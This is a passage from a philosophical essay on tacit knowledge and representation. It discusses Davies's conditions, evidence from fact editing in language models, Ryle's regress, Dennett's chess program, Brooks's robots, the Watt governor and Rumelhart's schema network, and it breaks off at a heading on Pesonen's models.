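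Ben has 20 dispositions, one for each word. Evans took each disposition to be an actual state of Ben, not just a regularity in what Ben does, and the same state helps to cause his understanding of ten different sentences. Evans did not suppose that Ben has the words "*a* stands for John" written in his brain.

### Davies's definition

Martin Davies developed this idea into a general account. On his definition, a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the causal structure inside the speaker mirrors that of the theory. Where the theory uses one clause to derive several results, one state or mechanism in the speaker must help cause all the corresponding responses. Ben, but not Ann, tacitly knows the theory that has a clause for each word.

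In 1990 Davies considered whether neural networks could have such knowledge. According to Budding, his account sets three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, such as questions about the Eiffel Tower that all have the answer "Paris", one component must help to produce all those outputs.
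- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that follow the pattern must share a physical property that engages this component. "Syntactic" here does not refer to grammar.

A network that had memorised every question with its answer would lack causal systematicity, however accurate its answers were.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations failed the condition of syntactic structure. A conventional program can use the same symbol for coffee wherever coffee comes up. A distributed network represents coffee by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" may differ somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern occurs in every case, the same component may not respond each time. Such a network can at most approximate the structure Davies requires, to the extent that similar patterns have similar effects.

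### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can meet Davies's conditions if we relax the one about syntactic structure. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to be close together in this space. Budding holds that inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property if their closeness leads the model to process them through the same mechanism.

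Her evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 studied models such as GPT-J. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", such a model continues with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the model's internal activity so that it no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to components called MLP modules in the model's middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that each module works like a table of keys and values. The activity for "Eiffel Tower" is a key, and the module outputs a value that carries properties of the tower, including its location.

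They then altered the weights of one module so that the key for the Eiffel Tower produced a value for Rome. The altered model generally gave the new location even when the prompt was worded differently, and its answers to unrelated prompts mostly stayed the same. In another example, after an edit changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. If the model had memorised each wording separately, we would expect an edit made with one wording not to change its answers to the others.

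These results suggest that one mechanism produces many answers, but they do not show that the model is organised like Ben. Different wordings of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" all express the same fact, and even Ann has a single link for "Fa" whether someone whispers or shouts it. To be organised like Ben, the model would need a component that contributes to many different facts about the Eiffel Tower, or to facts about the locations of many different things. The Brandenburg Gate example hints at this wider organisation, but the paraphrase tests do not establish it.

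Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits don't carry over to other wordings, and some affect unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in several processes. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing identified. An edit can therefore succeed in a place where the model doesn't store the fact. Budding suggests that the mechanism may extend over several layers. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to say which component the answers share.

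Budding's relaxed condition is also less secure than Davies's original, because closeness between inputs does not alone guarantee that the model will use the right mechanism. Two inputs can be close together and still need different treatment, such as "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is not in Paris." Her main evidence that the model usually uses the right mechanism comes from the same editing experiments she uses to support causal systematicity.

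A clearer result might show that the knowledge is not tacit. If the location of the Eiffel Tower had its own entry in one module and the model could retrieve it directly, that entry would be close to an explicit representation, even if researchers could find it only with edits or probes (simple functions trained to read facts from a network's activity). Budding allows for this possibility. She distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because observers need special tools to identify it from knowledge that is tacit because nobody could, even in principle, say what the states responsible for it mean.

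### Ramsey's objection

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey recalls that as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, he asked how the nodes and connections of neural networks were supposed to function as representations. People often shrugged and asked what else they could be doing. He responds with what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who says that a system contains a representation to explain how some state of the system functions as one. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, quotes Ramsey's comparison with a scientist who claims to have found a pump in an organism. If the structure only absorbs a chemical and never moves anything, it is more like a sponge than a pump.

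In the chapter *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey applies the challenge to the idea that a system tacitly represents information through what it is disposed to do. He thinks this confuses representations with the dispositions of the underlying machinery. If such dispositions were enough, Tonneau reports, a photocopier would know how to collate papers, and a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit hard. The objection also bears on Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early without storing a goal to do so. Robert Cummins discusses this example as a possible case of "inexplicit" information. As Sprevak summarises the argument, cognitive scientists could redescribe most of their supposed representations as causal relays or dispositions and continue their work much as before.

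Davies's definition excludes the vase, which fails the condition of semantic description because a blow does not have a meaning as a sentence does. The definition also explains a difference between Ann and Ben that a list of their responses cannot. Both are disposed to understand the same 100 sentences, but if each lost one link, Ann would lose one sentence and Ben would lose ten. Ramsey could correctly say that they have different dispositions to lose sentences, but this would not explain why Ben loses them in groups of ten. He does so because each group depends on a single internal state.

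This reply shows that the internal structure is useful in explanation, but not that it represents anything. An old mechanical till might have one gear that adds sales tax to the price of every taxable item. The prices stand for sums of money, the same key engages the gear each time, and replacing the gear would change all the totals. The till seems to satisfy Davies's conditions, so on his definition it tacitly knows the tax rate. Yet we can explain how it works by describing the gear and its effects, without supposing that the gear functions as a representation of the rate. Budding accepts that a common cause need not have a meaning of its own, and she leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

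Both sides of the wider dispute can therefore accept Evans's example. Those who think competence requires an internal model can point out that Ben's understanding depends on an internal structure that matches the structure of his language. Their opponents can reply that this structure need not include any statement of the rules. Ben may well have representations of John and of baldness, but he can understand "Fa" without a further representation of what *a* stands for.

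## Arguments that a system can know a domain without representing it

Some philosophers and roboticists go beyond cases like Ben's and draw bolder conclusions about what a knower doesn't need. Their examples include a fable about logic, a chess program, a steam engine and a carpenter's skill. Some of their arguments show at most that a knower must rely on something that isn't explicit. Others, if sound, would show that most of mental life doesn't involve representation.

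### The regress of rules

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a step from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises.

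The Tortoise's trouble is not a missing premise. He isn't prepared to move from the premises to the conclusion, and another sentence in the notebook cannot make him do so. As *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) recounts, Gilbert Ryle retold the story in 1946 about a dull pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the one follows from the others. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle extended the point from reasoning to skilled action. He was attacking the idea that a chef must recite recipes to himself before he can cook by them:

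1. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires first considering a rule for the action.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, a person would first have to consider a rule for considering rules, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of such steps, yet people do act intelligently.
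5. Therefore, some intelligent action does not depend on first considering a rule.

Ryle supports the second premise by pointing out that a person has to pick the relevant rule from thousands of others. A man about to rescue a swimmer would be silly to think of a cooking recipe. The person also has to apply the rule to a situation it does not describe in every detail, so a soldier cannot become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of assembly instructions, which are useful only to someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

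Ryle himself treats a skill as a complex disposition. It takes more than reliable success, since a clock that keeps good time isn't intelligent. Skilful people are also ready to notice and correct their lapses and to learn from other people's examples. This is close to what organised knowledge requires, and Ryle describes it entirely in terms of what people do and are ready to do.

The best reply accepts Ryle's conclusion but denies that it counts against inner representations. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following instructions. The little man stands in for mechanisms that psychologists have yet to describe. If those mechanisms can carry out instructions without further instructions, the regress stops.

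In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, de Sousa (1991) agrees with Carroll that no system can turn every rule it conforms to into an explicit premise. Every computer program relies on basic operations that the machine performs because of how it is built, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls its functional architecture. For example, a machine might store "p" and "if p then q" and then write "q" because of how its circuits work. It would explicitly represent both premises, but not the rule it used to infer "q" from them.

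Jason Stanley, who holds that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, also appeals to automatic mechanisms to stop the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this appeal cannot adequately explain skilful action. Julia Tanney raises a more basic objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She asks why we needed the representation to explain intelligent action if an automatic mechanism can select and apply it correctly without intelligence. She also warns that restating Ryle's argument in terms of mental representations assumes a picture of the mind that he rejected.

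A recipe explains why a cook adds cumin and not cinnamon, even if the cook reads it automatically, but not why the cook notices that the onions are about to burn. Representations can therefore explain what a person does even if some of their skill in doing it depends on something else. But the regress argument refutes the view that applying knowledge always means consulting a further representation.

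### The chess program and its queen

Dennett's example comes from the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program stored no such goal, so if the remark was also true, a system can have a belief or a goal that it does not represent.

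In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what inside the machine could make such a remark appropriate. He sets aside the possibility that a more general rule leads the program to construct the goal of moving its queen while it runs, because the goal would then be explicit. He describes several other ways a system can contain information.

Information can depend on the order in which a system does things. A program for finding electrical faults might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. The fact that it has reached the capacitors then carries the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory represents this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make early in a game,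 it will reach the queen too soon.

Information can also depend on the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist of two lefts, a right and a blue station wagon parked opposite. Nobody could work out his address from these alone, but they lead to the house as long as the streets and the car stay where they are. Likewise, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit them until only its queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in this case the goal of bringing out the program's queen belongs to the opponent.

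Finally, the program might contain an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. Cummins distinguishes executing such a rule from representing it. The chess system represents the positions of the pieces and uses those representations to choose moves, but it does not represent its own instructions. If they exist as a file on the computer, a different system, the interpreter, reads them. When the chess system executes the instruction, it has a disposition to bring out the queen, much as a rubber band has a disposition to stretch when pulled.

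Cummins concludes that a system can have a great deal of information that it doesn't represent, but not that it can have knowledge without representation. He thinks information counts as knowledge or belief only if the system represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning and can assess it against evidence. The chess program does not meet these conditions for the idea that its queen should come out early, so in his view it doesn't believe it. His analysis therefore supports Dennett's side less than it may seem to.

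*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) reports Fodor's reply that people can attribute beliefs and desires wherever they find it convenient, but that these attributions explain behaviour only when they pick out internal states that have the right content and cause the behaviour. He compares this with the word "water", which people used for all sorts of liquid until chemists discovered that H2O was responsible for water's important properties. The planets move according to Kepler's laws, but no state of a planet represents those laws and makes it move, so planets do not believe them. By this standard, the remark about the queen predicts the program's moves but does not identify their cause.

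This reply is largely right, but the search order and the scoring together do cause the early queen moves in the program that searches its pieces in order of value. If programmers gave aggressiveness less weight, the queen would tend to come out later. The remark describes a real weakness with an internal cause, but no part of that cause has the content that the queen should come out early. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, says that he has long praised the predictive power of descriptions in terms of belief and desire. He thinks Fodor lacks an argument from the usefulness of these descriptions to the conclusion that beliefs and desires are discrete inner causes.

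Chandler suggests that the program has a tacit desire if the function of its behaviour is to bring out the queen early. This would distinguish the program from the planets, whose motion has no function. The suggestion works less well for Cummins's cases, where the early queen moves are an unintended and usually harmful side effect.

The example is good evidence that a system can have a tendency without representing it. But the program represents the board throughout the game, so the example gives little evidence about whether anything could play chess without representing chess positions.

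### Robots, a steam governor and absent things

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building robots that had no central model of their surroundings. They gave each robot several layers of control, each connecting sensing fairly directly to movement. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places that its sonar detected.

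A later robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting drinks cans. Once it had lined itself up with a can, its arm began to move when the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped, without receiving any signal that a can was there. The hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Brooks argued that such a robot could use the world as its own model, by sensing it again whenever the robot needed information. Since his robots coped with cluttered and changing offices, he concluded that a central representation was the wrong starting point for building intelligent systems.

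The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a related argument in 1995 about the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms hanging from it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. An engineer could instead build a device that measured the speed, compared it with a stored target and calculated how far to move the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps.

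The physics is simple when the engine runs steadily. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, l their length, Ω the speed of rotation in radians per second and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

cos θ = g / (l Ω²).

When the governor's arms are half a metre long, their angle is about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute and about 69 degrees at 70. Van Gelder denies that the angle represents the speed, because the two match only when the engine is steady. When the speed changes, the arms take time to respond, and as they move they adjust the valve, which changes the speed again. He thinks equations for how the angle and the speed change together explain the governor better than any account in which one part passes information to another. If cognition works like this, much of it may not involve representation.

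William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, since the valve can respond to the speed only through the arms. If representations can be inaccurate, the delay need not count against his view, because the angle can represent the speed even when it is briefly inaccurate. He and van Gelder agree about how the governor works but disagree about whether linking the speed to the valve in this way is enough for representation.

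Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave a more far-reaching reply in 1994 to Brooks and others who wanted to do without representations. They pointed out that the favourite examples involve systems in constant contact with whatever they must respond to. The spindle always turns with the engine, and Herbert can always sense the room again. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent or never happen. A person planning tomorrow's journey has to take account of a train that isn't there yet, and someone wondering what would have happened if they had missed it has to consider an event that never occurs. Others involve abstract properties. Valuable objects need not look or feel alike, so no simple sensor could pick them all out.

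Clark and Toribio argue convincingly that when what matters is absent, something inside the person has to make up for its absence. Even in Brooks's own laboratory, when Maja Matarić wanted a robot called Toto to return to places it had visited, she had it build a map of landmarks, though she spread the map across the robot's behaviours instead of storing it in one place. But the argument does not show that the inner state must be explicit, or that it must resemble a picture or a sentence. It also leaves open how much of ordinary competence requires such a state.

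### Skilled coping and competence without comprehension

Hubert Dreyfus thought that knowing a domain requires very little representation of it. Salay (2010) reconstructs his case against the idea that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols in *Disentangling Representation from Conceptualisation*. If a machine recognises a birthday party by a rule, that rule will refer to other things, such as presents and guests, and the machine will need further rules to recognise those. The regress resembles Ryle's, but it concerns how symbols connect with the world.

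Dreyfus argues that a direct connection with things, such as a detector has, cannot give symbols their meaning, because a thing's meaning depends on other things and on human practices. A hammer, for example, is a hammer because of nails, boards, the practice of building and the skills of builders. Following Martin Heidegger, he holds that people pick up such practices by growing up among them, just as they learn to swim without learning a theory of swimming. On this view, a skilled person responds to the whole situation without first dividing it into objects and classifying them. Dreyfus concludes that the internal states behind such skills aren't representations of any kind.

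Salay accepts much of the premise, agreeing that people avoid obstacles and deal with much of their surroundings without representing them, but she rejects the conclusion. A teacher driving through traffic can also think about yesterday's class and how to do better next week, which requires some way of bringing absent situations to mind. It need not require general categories, because someone can remember a particular afternoon without classifying it. A state can therefore be a representation without being a concept, so an argument that skill does not depend on concepts leaves open whether it depends on representations.

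How a skill feels to the person who has it is also weak evidence about what happens inside them, as is the typist's inability to describe the keyboard. An experienced carpenter could be aware only of the work and still rely on an inner model. In a listening experiment that de Sousa cites, words played to one ear helped listeners settle the meaning of ambiguous speech in the other, even though they could not consciously report those words.

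John Krakauer, of the neurology department at Johns Hopkins, also argues that most intelligent behaviour is competence without comprehension, which does not need representations. An arctic fox, for example, survives perfectly well without worrying about what ice is. Krakauer takes representations to be what people use for overt, deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining Narnia. He thinks it is a mistake to treat cognitive maps and internal models in animals as early forms of what people use in abstract thought.

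Part of this conclusion follows from how Krakauer uses the word "representation". If only the materials of overt thought count as representations, then whatever guides Tolman's rats along a shortcut is not one, however closely it matches the layout of the maze. Nicholas Shea places a similar condition on concepts but allows that other representations need not meet it. Krakauer's more interesting claim is that explaining how a rat finds food will not explain how people understand black holes. This may well be true, but the rat could still have an inner map.

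### A learner that ranks five items

A small example shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose five items, A to E, have a fixed order, with A at the top. A trainer shows a learner only neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E) and each time tells it which item was correct, always the higher one. Psychologists have given tasks like this to children, monkeys and pigeons. The trainer then tests the learner on B and D, which it has never seen together. The learner can't choose between them by counting successes, because each was correct half the time in training.

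Imagine that the learner stores one number for each item, its strength, and always picks the item with the greater strength. All the strengths start at 0. After each trial, the learner raises one strength and lowers the other by the same amount, so that the correct item ends up exactly 1 ahead. These values are illustrative:

| After training on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
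| B over C | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| C over D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.88 | 0 |
| D over E | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| Many more rounds | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

After one round, the strengths are in the right order. With more training they approach the values in the last row, and the learner picks B over D because B's value (1) is greater than D's (−1). It will choose correctly on all ten pairs after training on only four of them.

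The strengths may represent the order or merely produce the right choices, but the learner certainly has no explicit representation of the fact that B comes before D. It has a separate vehicle for each item's strength, but none for the relation between B and D until it compares the two numbers. Similarly, the navigation program stores two positions but not the distance between them.

On Dretske's account, as Salay presents it, a state represents something if it varies with that thing, a lawful causal connection explains the variation, and the state has the function of carrying information about the thing. By this standard, the strengths plausibly represent the items' places in the order. They would have been reversed if the trainer had rewarded the items in the opposite order, and the learning process sets them so that the learner can choose correctly.

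Ramsey would require more for representation. Salay reports that he distinguishes a state that carries information from one that a system actually uses as a source of information. A critic could treat each strength as a pull towards an item, much as Hull described habits. The learner picks B because B's pull is stronger, and we can predict all its choices without mentioning an order. A defender can reply that the order explains why these pulls lead to correct choices for pairs the learner has never seen. The critic will answer that the order explains why the learner succeeds, but not how it works.

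Cummins's conditions on belief give a clearer negative answer. The learner has information about the order but no beliefs about it, because it cannot use the strengths as premises to work out which item is third or how many items lie between B and E. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. Given this distinction, everyone can agree that the learner compares two numbers and picks the item with the larger one, but still dispute whether those numbers also represent places in an order.

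Changing one number shows that the learner's knowledge has some organisation, whatever we call the strengths. If someone lowers the strength of B from 1 to −1.5, the learner will start to prefer both C and D to B, while its other choices stay the same. A learner with a separate entry for each pair would need two changes to produce the same result. The case also resembles Ben's tacit knowledge of what a word means, since one strength helps to produce four different choices.

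### How far the arguments reach

The regress and the five-item learner refute the claim that all knowledge is explicit. The regress shows that some of what a person knows must lie in how they use what they represent. The learner shows that a system can deal correctly with relations it has not stored. Denying that these cases involve knowledge would mean denying that people know how to reason, since nobody could reason from premises alone.

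The claim that someone could know a rich domain without any internal structure that corresponds to it is much stronger, and the learner gives us reason to be cautious about it. The learner succeeds because its strengths are numbers, which have an order, and so do the items. If the trainer added the rule that E beats A, no set of five strengths could produce all the right choices, since A would have to be both stronger and weaker than E. The learner would need a different internal structure to master a circular arrangement like that of rock, paper and scissors.

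The other examples also fail to show a system that knows a rich domain without representing it. The chess program represents the board, while Herbert and the governor each perform a narrow task in constant contact with the things relevant to it. Dreyfus's carpenter does know a rich domain, but nobody has shown that the carpenter's nervous system lacks a structure corresponding to tools, materials and their uses. Block's machine may come closest to lacking such a structure, since it stores conversations rather than an account of what they are about, but it is a poor example of organised knowledge.

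## Knowledge as belief organised by schemas

Someone who denies that knowledge consists of inner representations can say instead that to know a domain is to hold a connected body of true beliefs about it. Schemas, which are organised patterns of expectation about kinds of things and situations, give these beliefs their order by shaping what the knower expects and infers. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen expects a sink, takes the tall white cabinet for a refrigerator and looks there for the milk. On this view, she can know all this about kitchens without a separate inner item for each belief.

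The thesis joins ideas that different authors defended separately. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought schemas into the study of memory. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues argued that a system can have schemas without storing them. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, Ruth Barcan Marcus and Eric Schwitzgebel have argued that belief is a pattern of tendencies. One can accept any of these ideas without the others. The combined thesis is more modest than the claim that a knower has no representations at all. It allows for many representations but doesn't require one for every belief.

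### From Bartlett's readers to a network of rooms

In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett described giving English readers a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and asking them to reproduce it, often several times over weeks or months. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional, with canoes becoming boats and seal hunting becoming fishing. A fading copy of the story would explain why the canoes disappeared, but not why boats replaced them. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what they remember, guided by schemas they have built from past experience.

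Experimental psychologists long rejected the idea of a schema as too vague. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson made it precise by writing schemas as data structures for computers. Each had slots to fill, with default values for any left empty. Rumelhart and colleagues thought these structures were too rigid, because a default should depend on what else is true of the case. For example, someone who learns that a bedroom contains a sofa should also expect a larger room. They built a small neural network to show how this could happen.

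The network has 40 units, each standing for a descriptor such as "oven", "sofa", "telephone" or "very small". To get data, the researchers asked two people to imagine an office and say which of the 40 descriptors fitted it, then to do the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom. They repeated this until they had 16 descriptions of each type of room, or 80 in all. They then calculated the weight of the connection between each pair of units, *i* and *j*, from how often the two descriptors occurred together:

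weight = ln [ P(both) × P(neither) / ( P(only *i*) × P(only *j*) ) ]

The invented counts below show how this works for 80 rooms, 16 of which have an oven:

| Oven and ... | Both | Oven only | Other only | Neither | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator | 15 | 1 | 1 | 63 | 6.9 |
| telephone | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| sofa | 1 | 15 | 15 | 49 | −1.5 |

Descriptors that go together get a positive weight between them, those that exclude each other get a negative one, and those that occur independently get zero. Each unit also has a bias, a constant input that is positive if its descriptor usually applies and negative if it usually doesn't.

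To run the network, the researchers fix one or two units on. The program then picks another unit at random and adds its bias to the input from all the other units, multiplying each one's activation by the weight between them. If the total is above zero, the program moves the unit's activation towards 1, and otherwise towards 0. It repeats this with other units until nothing changes. Every step that changes an activation increases a measure of how well the whole pattern fits together:

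goodness = Σ (weight between *i* and *j*) × aᵢ × aⱼ + Σ (input to *i*) × aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, and the first sum covers every pair of units. The network therefore climbs to a peak of goodness and stays there.

With "ceiling" and "oven" fixed on, the network turns on "coffee cup" weakly, then "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", then "toaster" and "coffeepot". It settles with 15 units on, which together describe a typical kitchen. Starting from "desk" produces an office, and "bathtub" produces a bathroom. About a trillion combinations of units are possible, but the network always settles into one of the same five when it starts from a single descriptor.

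The result also changes sensibly with the starting point. The typical bedroom is medium-sized, but when the researchers fixed "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The larger patterns also contain smaller ones. The typical office has neither a window nor drapes, but if either is present, adding the other improves the fit.

The network stores 780 weights and 40 biases, and uses the same ones for all five rooms. No unit stands for kitchens, and no stored record lists what a kitchen contains. "Schemata are not things," Rumelhart and colleagues write. The kitchen pattern exists only while the network is in that state, but the network keeps its tendency to produce the pattern when given "oven" as input.

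The model is a demonstration, not evidence about how people store what they know. The researchers adjusted some of the data to bring out their points, and they set the weights by formula instead of having the network learn them. The model also cannot represent how things are arranged, so it cannot distinguish a kitchen with the clock above the stove from one with the clock by the door. Its units have meanings, and "oven" has its own unit, which is an explicit representation by any ordinary standard. The researchers expected a more realistic network to represent a television by a pattern over many finer features, but those features would still stand for something. The model therefore shows that a system can do without an explicit schema, but not that it can do without representations of the things the schema organises.

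### Why belief may fit better than representation

For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism also includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, and that he treats someone with only some of the relevant dispositions as a borderline believer. Allowing for borderline belief suits knowledge of a domain, which people often have only in part. For example, a lodger half believes that the light switch is on the left if they can say so but keep reaching to the right.

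People also believe far more than they could have stored. The cook believes that a refrigerator is heavier than a cup, heavier than two cups, and so on. To cover such cases, Barrios, in *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*, draws on Mark Crimmins's account, in which a person tacitly believes something if, in the relevant ways, they are disposed to form beliefs and intentions and to attempt actions as if they believed it explicitly. On the representationalist picture, people derive such beliefs from other beliefs, as they do the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president. That may be how the mind works, but whether a belief is derived or stored doesn't seem to affect who believes what. A cook who works out on the spot that the refrigerator is heavy and one who remembers it will both ask for help moving it.

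Beliefs also change together. In an experiment that Barrios cites, John Opfer and Robert Siegler taught preschool children that plants can move towards goals. The children immediately inferred that plants are alive, as animals are, and drew further conclusions from this. This is evidence that the children's knowledge was organised, but not that it lacked representations, since a map is a representation and also allows many changes at once.

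The room network is good at revising its description of a particular room, but it has no comparable way to revise what it has stored about rooms in general. Suppose most kitchens no longer have telephones. A person can learn this from one sentence, but someone correcting the network would have to change the weights between "telephone" and the stove, the sink, the toaster and everything else typical of kitchens.

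### Stored schemas and inner causes

Many psychologists would object to using schemas to support a thesis about knowledge without representation, because they take schemas to be representations. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that, on the conventional view, schemas are the main contents of memory. But the usual evidence for schemas does not show that people store them as separate items. We would expect Bartlett's readers to replace canoes with boats whether they had a stored frame for journeys by water or only a large set of associations.

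A critic could say that the network's weights are representations too. The weight between "oven" and "refrigerator" has its own vehicle, reflects how often the two occur together and would make the network's output wrong if the two people had imagined kitchens badly. A defender can reply with Cummins's distinction between executing an instruction and representing it. On this view, the weight affects how the network runs, but no part of the network uses it as information about kitchens. It is hard to say who is right, but even if each weight represents a pairing, none represents what a kitchen is like.

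Representationalists such as Fodor also insist that a belief must be an inner cause of behaviour. A dispositionalist can accept that every belief has causes inside the head without accepting that each belief has a separate cause. The network's expectation of a toaster in a kitchen comes from its weights, many of which also produce its expectation of a coffeepot. The weights cause each expectation without separately representing it, just as Dennett's chess program moves its queen early although no part of the program represents that it should.

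But everyday explanations often need something more specific. Suppose a woman believes that the telephone is ringing in the hall and that her keys are there. Either belief would be enough to make her go, but she goes because of the telephone. We can't explain this by saying that she would have stayed without the belief about the telephone, because she would still have gone for her keys. The natural explanation is that she went because of a thought about the telephone, not one about the keys. A dispositionalist should probably accept that she represented the telephone at that moment. This is compatible with the thesis, because a passing thought need not be a copy of a stored item, just as the network's kitchen pattern is not a copy of a stored kitchen.

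### Barrios on believing a grammar

Barrios argues that some of what linguists call knowledge of language cannot be belief. English speakers accept "John likes himself" and reject "John's mother likes himself". Linguists have explained this with the principle that a word like "himself" needs a suitable antecedent nearby in the sentence's structure. Stating the principle requires technical concepts such as c-command, a relation between positions in the branching tree that linguists draw for a sentence. In the second sentence, "John" is inside the phrase "John's mother", so it does not c-command "himself". If believing the principle requires these concepts, and ordinary speakers lack them, then they do not believe it, even tacitly.

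Barrios tests whether someone has a concept tacitly by asking whether they can apply it directly in several areas of thought. He imagines an engineer who uses her concept of a parabola to work out the path of a projectile, design an antenna and describe Napoleon's career. Young children cannot define "animate", but they use the distinction between animate and inanimate things in much the same way. Four-year-olds find "The chair is asleep" silly, and children can pretend that a doll is alive. Speakers' sensitivity to c-command, by contrast, seems to help them only with language. Similarly, linguists and psychologists can use trigonometry to describe how a fielder catches a ball, but being able to catch does not help the fielder in a trigonometry lesson.

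Susan Dwyer and Paul Pietroski have argued that grammar does influence decisions beyond language. They imagine a man called Bloggs who learns that there is money in the left-hand box whenever an experimenter utters a grammatical sentence, and in the right-hand box otherwise. His grammar then helps him choose a box. Barrios replies with a second man, Ploggs, who has to choose according to whether he sees a circle or a square. Ploggs's visual system finds the edges of the shape by a process that scientists describe with advanced mathematics. This process helps him get the money, but nobody would conclude that he has the mathematical concepts. In both cases, the man reasons only from the judgement that the underlying process produces.

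This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the assumption, which Barrios does not defend, that concepts belong to the whole person and not to a part of the mind. His argument is also limited, since he allows that speakers may believe less abstract things, such as that "I went there yesterday" is acceptable and "I yesterday went there" is not. There is no end to such beliefs, and a dispositional account suits them well. A speaker can therefore have a large body of beliefs about English sentences that is organised by a grammar the speaker does not believe. Likewise, someone who expects to see a refrigerator near an oven need not believe anything about weights. The thesis has to allow that, even if knowledge is a body of belief, something other than belief can organise it.

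### Truth and good grounds

A body of belief can be well organised and mostly false. An experienced astrologer knows what to expect of a Scorpio, draws conclusions from a birth date and adjusts them when the client gives a time of birth. Schemas can also cause mistakes, as when Bartlett's readers remembered boats. The room network's typical kitchen has a telephone, which was a reasonable expectation in 1986 but would often be wrong today.

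Truth isn't enough either, because a belief can be true by luck, as when people saw a mirage and happened to find water under a rock. To exclude such luck, philosophers have proposed conditions such as sensitivity, which means the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, and safety, which means the belief could not easily have been false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even an artificial system's beliefs could meet both conditions, since the system could form them by methods as reliable as we like.

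Whether a schema's expectations are well founded depends on where they came from. The network's weights come from rooms that two people imagined, so they are only as reliable as those people's ideas of a room. The same weights could have come from a careful survey of real houses. The thesis must therefore also require that the knower acquired these beliefs in a way that makes their truth more than luck. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires an inner model needs the same condition, because a model can be detailed and coherent but wrong.

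### Pesonen's models

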